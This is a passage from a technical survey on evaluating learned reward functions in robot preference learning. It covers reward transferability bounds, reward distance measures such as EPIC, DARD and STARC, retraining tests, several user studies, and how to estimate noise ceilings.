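The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of how the experts behave. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies the case where demonstrations are limited. It calls a learned reward r̂ ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the optimal behaviour for r̂ comes within ε of the best achievable value of the true objective. As in the work of Rolland and colleagues, this objective includes a bonus for randomness.

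Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The learned reward is the negative of the true reward, so it is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the expert does. Since actions have no effect, the expert chooses at random, and so would an agent with the learned reward.

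In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but a small β makes the reward hard to distinguish from its reverse. With β = 0.01, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward would take it about 50.2% of the time. An observer would need to see roughly 50,000 choices in that state for this difference to reach two standard errors.

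In a third environment, an agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted reward. The paper's formula for this environment appears to contain a misprint, but the figure matches an environment where an agent can choose to stay in state 0 or move, and cannot leave state 1. Starting from state 0, the best achievable total is about 15.5, including the bonus for randomness. An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 with probability 96% at each step and gets only 5.9, a loss of about 9.6. An agent that starts in state 1 loses nothing, so the average loss over the two equally likely starts is about 4.8.

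To address this, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how different the experts' environments are. In each environment, the constants and shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace of all possible rewards r(s, a). The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, which is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the constants, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

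Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward. Then, under some conditions on the randomness bonus and on how often each state occurs, the loss in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and η and σ are constants of the problem. For the two mug controllers, θ₂ is about 84 degrees. In the two-state example with β = 0.01, it is about 0.4 degrees, which makes the bound more than 40,000 times weaker if the constants are equal. The angle serves a similar purpose to the task diversity ν in the theory of shared features, where a small positive value also meant that learning was possible but needed much more data.

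A second theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to a new environment if the largest principal angle between that environment and the expert's is small. That angle is 84 degrees for the mug controllers, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee for the swap.

The bounds are too loose to certify a real robot. With the usual entropy bonus at weight 1, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the guarantee from two experts contains a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their results as sufficient conditions for the worst case. In their grid-world experiment, two experts acted under north and east winds, and the researchers tested the recovered reward under a south wind and in a windless grid with shifted commands. The reward transferred better when stronger winds made the experts' environments more different, which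 supports the general pattern in the bounds.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Comparing reward values directly would be misleading, because the true and shaped rewards for the mug differ by up to 10 on a single step but lead to the same behaviour on the old controller. A distance between rewards should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, just as a linear probe ignores invertible mixing of features.

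Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) does this in two steps. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential added to R cancels out. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for opposite rewards. Correlation also ignores differences in scale.

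The choice of steps matters a great deal. For the true and shaped mug rewards, with all positions and commands equally likely, the distances are:

| Steps used in the comparison | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Those possible on the old controller | 0 |
| Those possible on either controller | 0.91 |
| Those possible on the new controller | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness in a maze, using a reward designed to fool the test. This reward matched the true one except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 on steps from random movement and 0.00005 on an expert's steps, because neither often reached that spot. Mixing the two sets of steps raised the distance to 0.397.

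If the comparison data adequately covers the steps that optimal policies take, a small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, even in an untested environment. The regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how much more often some step occurs under the optimal policies than in the comparison data. K is at least 1, so even a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 1.6‖R‖ when γ = 0.9.

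EPIC's first step combines states at random, so it may evaluate the reward for a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such moves, so its value for them is likely to be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment instead. DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC in simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, but the paper doesn't prove a regret bound.

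Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping, along with any differences between next states that average out under the environment's dynamics.
2. Divide each reward by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the STARC distance between two rewards is zero if and only if they rank all policies in the same order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Regret here is measured as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

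These guarantees apply only to the environment used to calculate the distance. For the two mug rewards, the STARC distance is zero with the old controller and the largest possible with the new one. EPIC doesn't depend on any one environment's dynamics, but it has no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance can give such a bound for arbitrary environments, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect.

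Skalse and colleagues measured how well reward distances correlate with regret, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In larger environments, STARC has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far too high. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90 instead of the correct 0. This was still lower than the estimates for a reward with a second target (1.26), a random reward (1.38) and the reversed reward (1.71).

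All three distances compare a learned reward against the true reward, which is rarely available outside simulations. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward at a distance of 0.1 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But nobody can measure the stand-in's distance from the true reward without having the true reward. Another suggestion is to compare rewards learned by different methods and trust those that agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share training data, because they may share its errors.

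### Training a fresh agent on the learned reward

Many systems learn a reward and a policy together. The policy produces behaviour, people compare examples of it, and the comparisons update the reward. A good final policy doesn't show that the reward could train another one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests this by freezing the learned reward, using it to train a new agent from scratch, and scoring that agent with the true reward.

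They tried this on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, with simulated preferences. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. Training the original agents for longer improved their performance but made the new agents perform worse.

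McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons became too one-sided. With 8 million steps, most comparisons showed good running, so the reward had little information about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. The original agent had already passed that stage.

In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The original agents had rarely visited the other room, and the learned reward sometimes had high values there by accident. Averaging five separately trained reward networks reduced these accidental peaks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. Both tasks are simple, so averaging may not work at a larger scale.

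Gleave and colleagues had seen a similar failure in their maze. They trained new agents in the original maze and in one with the wall in a different place. The table shows the agents' true return, where values closer to zero are better. They computed the distances from steps taken by moving randomly in the original maze.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Original maze | Changed maze |
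|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from true reward values | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The method that learned from demonstrations trained a policy alongside each reward. These policies scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Evaluating only these policies would have missed the problem with the rewards, but both the EPIC distance and retraining revealed it, even without moving the wall.

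*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward using human preferences. New agents trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair had. A retraining test should therefore also vary the length of training.

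### Changing the dynamics as well as the weights

Evaluations of test preference accuracy (TPA) usually vary the reward weights but take all their comparisons from one environment. For long runs from the same starting position, the shaped mug reward would score 100% on the old controller and 0% on the new one.

A more demanding test combines held-out weights with held-out dynamics. Twenty test rewards and five environments give 100 combinations. For each reward, the experimenter fits a head on the frozen representation using comparisons from the original environment, then trains a new agent on the resulting reward in each of the five environments. An agent trained on the true reward in each environment serves as a control, as in Tien and colleagues' check. The worst combinations are worth reporting as well as the average.

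Some of the changes should alter what the robot's actions do, such as different motors, friction or loads. Moving the laptop tests whether φ follows the right object, but may leave the effect of every command unchanged. In small simulations, the experimenter can use principal angles to measure how far each test environment is from the original. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory doesn't yet apply to a robot arm with continuous movements, so the experimenter has to choose the changes for it by judgement.

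## Evaluating with real people, whose true features are unknown

Nobody has a list of a real person's true features, and researchers have dealt with this in three ways.

Some researchers assign participants a preference, such as keeping the mug away from the laptop, and check whether the robot learns it. Because the researchers know the correct preference, they can test whether people are able to get it across to the robot, but not whether the robot would have discovered what those people care about at home.

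Others let people follow their own preferences and measure how well the learned reward predicts held-out choices. The tests on PRISM conversations described earlier work this way. However, these tests don't show which features the model used, even when it predicts correctly, and a wrong prediction may be due to a mistake by the person rather than the model.

Researchers can also ask people to rate the robot's behaviour or rank several versions of it. Their answers can reflect things that no researcher thought of. However, they depend on what people happened to see, and a robot can make a good impression without having learned much.

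### SIRL's user study

For the user study in *SIRL* (2023), Bobu and colleagues used the simulated robot arm with only two features: the hand's height above the table and its horizontal distance from the laptop. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from a university campus, most with a technical background.

The participants first heard a description of the two features and some examples of preferences a person might have. After practising, each answered 100 similarity questions. They could replay the paths and turn the view. The researchers assigned each participant a scenario with a preference only after these questions. In one, there was smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. In another, the mug was also empty, so the robot should stay high and close to the laptop. Each participant then answered 100 preference questions.

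The researchers trained one shared representation on all 1,000 similarity answers. They compared it with a random network, which had appeared to be the strongest realistic alternative in the simulations. SIRL's feature prediction error (FPE) was about half that of the random network (p < 0.0001).

To measure test preference accuracy (TPA), they fitted a reward to 70 of a participant's preference answers and tested it on the other 30, repeating this for 50 random splits. They also ran one version in which the tested participant had contributed no data to the representation, and another with simulated preference answers. The table shows the results of the statistical test comparing SIRL with the random network in each version.

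| Similarity answers from | Preference answers from | Difference between SIRL and random |
|---|---|---|
| All ten participants | The same participants | F(1, 18) = 6.02, p = 0.025 |
| The other nine participants | The held-out participant | F(1, 18) = 4.75, p = 0.043 |
| All ten participants | A simulation with ten rewards | F(1, 18) = 16.11, p < 0.001 |

SIRL had the higher average accuracy in all three versions. Leaving a participant out of the training made almost no difference, so similarity judgements from some people can help a robot learn the preferences of others. But the gains with real answers were modest, and Bobu and colleagues describe the effect as much smaller than in simulation, partly because the paths were hard to judge on a screen. With ten participants, p-values of 0.025 and 0.043 are weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

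The test may not have made the best use of the data. Its 18 degrees of freedom imply that it treated the 20 scores, two for each participant, as if they came from 20 different people. Comparing each participant's two scores directly would remove the variation caused by some people answering more consistently than others.

SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose assigned preference involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the representation had mixed the two features. The representation in the earlier example, which contained only the sum of two features, likewise made some combinations of them easy to learn and others impossible.

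### Why the error measures agreement with the designers

Halving the FPE could mean a large or a small improvement in what the representation contains. The share of variance in the features that is explained could have risen from 20% with the random network to 60% with SIRL, or from 80% to 90%.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose the features on which they scored the probe. They wrote formulas for height and distance, described both features to the participants, and then checked whether the network recovered the formulas from the participants' answers. A low FPE therefore shows that people understood the description and could convey it through similarity judgements, but not that they would have noticed the two features on their own. This is why Bobu and colleagues wrote that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representation. They suggest a later study with people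 who already know their robot and receive much less guidance.

A representation could even score badly because it accurately captures what a person cares about. Suppose that, when it comes to the laptop, a participant cares only whether the mug comes within 20 centimetres of it. If the distances in the test are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, a representation that contains exactly this feature explains only 48% of the variance in distance. The probe would make it look as if more than half of the laptop feature were missing. If the participant also cared about how smoothly the arm moved, capturing smoothness would not raise the representation's score.

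Telling people what to attend to is likely to change their similarity judgements, and psychologists sometimes do this on purpose. To obtain a separate model of similarity for each kind of attribute, *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* asked different groups to compare the same 190 objects by their visible properties, their function, or where one would find them.

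Some of SIRL's participants also found it hard to trade off the two features. If one path matches a second path in height and a third path in distance from the laptop, a person has to decide which match matters more. Similarity judgements may then depend partly on preferences, although the method's main advantage is supposed to be that they don't.

### Later studies with an assigned reward

Three robot studies from 2026 also assigned participants their preferences. They tested ways of learning the weights on predefined features, so they don't evaluate a learned representation. They do show how much the results depend on the instructions.

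*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for choosing preference questions. The method plans a path for each of several rewards the user might have, and looks for the environment and pair of paths that would be most informative to ask about. Twenty-five participants answered six questions per task. Their assigned goals were to keep a robot arm carrying coffee from passing over electronics and to keep a delivery robot off asphalt roads. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the assigned one.

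| How the robot chose its questions | Coffee task | Delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in varied environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Paths based on its current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random paths in the coffee task. That task had a few outliers, and Tung and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have followed the instructions.

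Participants can also follow the instructions and still have a different reward from the assigned one. In the coffee task, the assigned weights were −2 for passing over electronics, −1 for path length and −0.1 for passing over fruit or accessories, and the instructions described the preferred behaviour in words. Suppose a participant avoided electronics as instructed but did not care about path length. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, this person's reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the assigned one, so a method that learned it perfectly would score below CRED's median.

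Merker and colleagues tested their framework for finding neglected features with 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. The researchers told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and people. When requesting a demonstration, the robot either gave no guidance, showed how it would currently carry the mug, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The participants gave 216 demonstrations in all.

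The researchers added these demonstrations to an initial set, then measured how good the robot's top-rated paths were under the assigned reward, on a scale where the best and worst available paths differ by 1. Naming the feature improved the score by 0.021. The other two requests worsened it, by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001).

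However, when the robot had named a feature, the learning algorithm also relied on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the initial ones for the rest. Without this treatment, naming the feature made the score worse by 0.017, about as much as the other requests did. When the algorithm treated all three requests the same way, the differences between them were no longer significant. So most of the benefit came from knowing what the participants were trying to show, and there is little evidence that their movements were better. Assigning the reward makes this analysis possible, because researchers can score every variant of the algorithm against the same standard.

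The twelve participants had the same written goal but interpreted it in at least two ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. The same happened with the distance to a person. The standard deviation between participants in this distance rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 when the robot said it was uncertain about it, while the average hardly changed (0.412 and 0.418).

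A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with preference questions. Another 12 people heard the same four goals and answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The robot had already seen demonstrations that neglected one feature. In half the conditions it kept the beliefs these demonstrations suggested, and in the other half it discarded what they implied about the neglected feature. Independently of whether it discarded those beliefs, the robot either named the feature before the questions or didn't.

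Both changes improved the learned reward (F(1, 11) = 126.68 for the corrected beliefs and 71.92 for naming the feature, both p < 0.001), and each made the other more effective. These effects are very large for a study of 12 people, partly because the design removed most other sources of variation. A simulated demonstrator provided the initial demonstrations, so every participant started from the same point. The robot was always right about which feature had been neglected. Before each condition, participants also watched three example paths chosen with the assigned reward, so they saw what the reward favored as well as hearing it described.

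Participants did not clearly prefer the methods that learned best. On average, they ranked the robot with both changes 2.08 and the robot with neither 2.75, where 1 is best, but the differences between the four versions were not significant (p = 0.23). One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, which the assigned reward specified but the list of four goals did not.

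### The noise ceiling

When people follow their own preferences, no model can predict all their answers, because they sometimes misjudge a path, lose concentration or press the wrong button. The highest accuracy a model can reach despite these mistakes is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose each answer matches the person's true preference with probability 0.85. Then:

- A model that always knows the true preference scores 85%.
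- A model that is right about the true preference 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. The second term covers the cases where the model and the person make the same mistake.
- If the person answers the same question twice, the two answers agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%.

An experimenter can't observe the 0.85, but can observe the 74.5% by repeating some questions. If a is the share of repeated questions with the same answer both times, the probability p that an answer is correct is

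p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.745, the square root is 0.7 and p is 0.85. If s is the model's measured accuracy, its accuracy at predicting the true preference is

(s − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

For s = 0.78, this gives 0.63/0.7 = 90%.

The correction can greatly change what a result means. In the re-test on PRISM, the VRF method predicted 61.6% of new users' choices. If those choices matched the users' true preferences 85% of the time (p = 0.85), the model was right about the true preferences only 67% of the time. If they matched 65% of the time, the model was right 89% of the time and has little room to improve. Without an estimate of p, we can't tell whether low accuracy comes from a poor model or from inconsistent users.

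These formulas assume that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that people answer half the questions correctly every time and the other half correctly 70% of the time. The ceiling is still 85%, but repeated answers now agree 79% of the time, and the formula puts the ceiling at 88%. The estimate is also too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it, so the two copies of a question should be far apart, with the positions of the paths swapped.

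The model may also make most of its errors on the hard questions, since these often compare two paths of nearly equal value. A model that gets all the easy questions right and 80% of the hard ones is 90% accurate overall, but it scores 81% instead of 78%.

Estimating the ceiling for one person requires many repeated questions. With 20 repeats, the agreement rate has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. An error of that size in either direction would put the estimate of p at 77% or 91%. Pooling 20 repeats from each of ten people narrows this range to 83–87%, but it hides differences between them.

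The model's score is uncertain as well. In SIRL's study, each split left 30 questions for testing, so one participant's accuracy has the standard error of about 7 percentage points mentioned earlier. A model that would score 78% in the long run could easily score 85% and seem to have reached the ceiling. Averaging over 50 splits reduces the effect of any particular split but adds no new answers. Even if all 100 answers served as test questions, the standard error would be 4 points. The average over ten participants is more precise, with an error of about 2 points from the limited number of questions, plus any error from real differences between people.

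In SIRL's study, accuracy rose slightly for both representations when simulated preference answers replaced the real ones, an indirect sign of noise in people's answers. Bobu and colleagues conclude that this noise can be substantial. The comparison doesn't isolate noise, though, because the simulated users also applied the assigned features exactly, while real participants may have understood them differently.

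The ceiling on accuracy depends on the questions as well as the people. CRED's participants found its questions easier than those of the two alternatives, with median ratings of 6 out of 7 against 4.5 and 5. People probably make fewer mistakes on easier questions. If each method were tested on questions it chose, the one with the easiest questions could have the highest accuracy without having learned the most. Testing every method on the same questions avoids this.

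### Asking people to judge the result

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested calibrated features, which adjust to the context, with 12 people aged 22 to 65. Participants had no assigned preference. They taught the robot how far to stay from a person depending on the sharpness of a utensil, and how far to stay from a stove depending on its heat. For each feature, they answered 100 questions of the kind used in the simulations.

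The researchers then trained three versions of the feature, using the first 25 answers, the first 50 and all 100. Participants inspected these three and the original, unadjusted feature without knowing which was which. A display showed each feature's value at 5,000 positions of the robot's hand, and a slider let them change the context. Participants rated each version on four statements, for a total score between 4 and 28, and ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4.

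| Answers used for training | Rating, stove | Rating, person | Average rank, stove | Average rank, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 3.08 | 3.50 |
| 25 | 18.3 | 20.5 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| 50 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 2.00 | 1.58 |

Averaged over both features, participants rated every trained version significantly higher than the original. They also rated versions trained with 50 answers significantly higher than those trained with 25, but there was no significant difference between 50 and 100. Ratings and ranks didn't always match. For the stove, the version trained with 25 answers was rated clearly higher than the original feature but had the same average rank.

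This is good evidence that people can teach such adjustments and recognise the result. It is weaker evidence that the features were personal, because the only untrained alternative ignored context. When participants wrote down what they wanted before teaching, six of the 12 gave the same general rule for the person, that sharper utensils should stay further away, and seven gave the same general rule for the stove. A version trained by somebody else might therefore have satisfied many of them. Including one such version among the four would show how much the ratings depend on a participant's own answers.

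The other participants had more specific wishes. One wanted the robot to stay at least half the counter's width away whenever the stove was on. Another wanted more distance from a hotter stove, except when the robot was holding a spatula. Statements like these can serve as a partial answer key. For example, the rule about half the counter's width implies answers for many pairs of positions, and an experimenter could check the learned feature against them without asking for a rating. But even in this study, the researchers chose the features and told participants which part of the context to consider.

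Ratings of the teaching process can favour a different method from measures of accuracy. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people to rank ways for a robot arm to hand them an object and gestures for a small robot to express an emotion. An autoencoder had learned four features for the arm and six for the gestures. The participants followed their own preferences, which nobody can observe directly, so the researchers relied on ratings.

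They compared three ways of choosing the options to show. One selects the options whose ranking would be most informative. Another, called CMA-ES, moves towards options that the user has ranked highly. Their own method, CMA-ES-IG, does the same but also keeps the options easy to tell apart. On a scale where 2 is best and 0 is worst, the average ranks were 1.48 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.89 for CMA-ES and 0.63 for the method that selects the most informative options.

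The methods ranked differently in simulations of four other robot tasks. Choosing the most informative questions gave the most accurate estimates of users' preferences in all four, though by a small margin. But with this method, the robot asks about options that it currently estimates to be equally good. As the estimate improves, these options tend to be mediocre for the user too, so the robot seems to make no progress even while it is learning. Dennler and colleagues can't say which method learned most about the 14 real participants. They could have tested accuracy, as well as collecting ratings, by adding a few rankings at the end that were the same for every method.

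Safety limits what people can judge on a physical robot. In their study of preference questions, Merker and colleagues showed people simulated paths because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be dangerous. With a safety filter, people would see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues warn that reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people would reject.

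### Dimensions that nobody chose in advance

Psychologists have used similarity judgements on a much larger scale to find out what people notice. *Core dimensions of human material perception* collected more than 1.8 million judgements about sets of three photographs, drawn from 600 pictures of 200 kinds of material. The researchers derived the dimensions from these judgements instead of choosing them beforehand, and found 36, including ones they could describe as "green" and "repetitive". SIRL's participants gave 1,000 judgements about paths that differed in two features they already knew about.

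A noise ceiling also helps here, because it indicates whether the dimensions account for everything systematic in the answers. With three possible answers, guessing scores 33%. Suppose that, for a typical set of three pictures, 70% of people give the most common answer. A single model for everyone can then score at most 70%. If the learned dimensions predict 62% of answers, they cover about 78% of the range between guessing and the ceiling. If they reach the ceiling, no predictable disagreement remains from which to learn another shared dimension.

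This ceiling differs from the one for a single person. If two people each answer with perfect consistency but disagree about half the questions, a shared model can't exceed 75% accuracy, while a personal model could reach 100%. A study of a shared representation with personal heads therefore needs to ask each person some questions more than once. Asking everyone some of the same questions is also useful, because it shows how much of the apparent noise is disagreement between people.

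Reaching the ceiling would not show that each output of the network matches something a person notices. SIRL's training depends only on distances between embeddings, and rotating the whole representation doesn't change those distances. A network could predict every similarity judgement and still spread a feature such as distance from the laptop across all six of its outputs.

### Checks without an answer key

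Repeated questions can also help an experimenter find out what a representation is missing. Suppose again that a person answers correctly 85% of the time and a model is right about the true preference 90% of the time. When the model disagrees with a single answer, the model is wrong in only 39% of cases, but this rises to 78% when the person has given the same answer twice. Disagreements with a repeated answer are therefore the best ones to ask the person about. If an owner keeps rejecting a path that the model rates highly, the owner may be able to explain that it passes too close to the cat.

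An experimenter can also check whether training finds the same features again by dividing the participants into two groups, training a separate representation on each group's answers, and calculating the canonical correlations between the two over the same set of paths. A high correlation means that the representations share at least one feature. Because any network preserves some of its input, the correlation between two networks trained on randomly shuffled answers serves as a baseline. Comparing two training runs on identical data shows how much the result depends on chance. To account for chance, Merker and colleagues repeated the reward learning 100 times in their study of explanations and reported the median.

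A feature can be stable and still not be the right one. If a cup stands next to the laptop in every scene, both groups' representations may contain the distance from the cup. If all participants have heard the same description, agreement between the groups may only reflect that description. The shared description also limits SIRL's result for held-out participants, who had learned about the same two features as everyone else.

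People can also try to name what the network has learned. The experimenter shows them paths with high, medium and low values of one output and asks what changes. It is encouraging if different people give similar names, but people are good at finding patterns, so the names need to be tested. A second group can be given only the name and pairs of new paths, and asked which path in each pair has more of the named quality. If their answers match the network's values no more often than chance, the name is wrong. For a representation like SIRL's, which training can rotate freely, it makes sense to look for directions that people can name instead of testing each output separately.

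The most direct check is to change one feature and hold the rest fixed. An owner compares two paths that differ only in how close they pass to the laptop, and the experimenter tests whether the learned reward predicts the choice. This can reveal a missing feature that random questions would miss. Suppose again that an owner cares equally about four independent features, that the representation lacks the laptop, and that the owner answers correctly 85% of the time. On random questions, the missing feature lowers the expected score from 85% to 73%, which is easy to overlook with 30 questions and a standard error of about 8 points. On 30 questions that vary only the distance from the laptop, the expected score falls to 50%. The two paths should differ clearly in that distance, because people answer less reliably when the difference is small.

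The same method can expose spurious features. If the experimenter changes the colour of the table and the owner says it makes no difference, the learned reward should stay the same. Each test requires a guess about what might matter, so the method can't produce a complete list of a person's features. But it measures the effect of a feature on the person's choices, whether or not that feature was on the designers' list.
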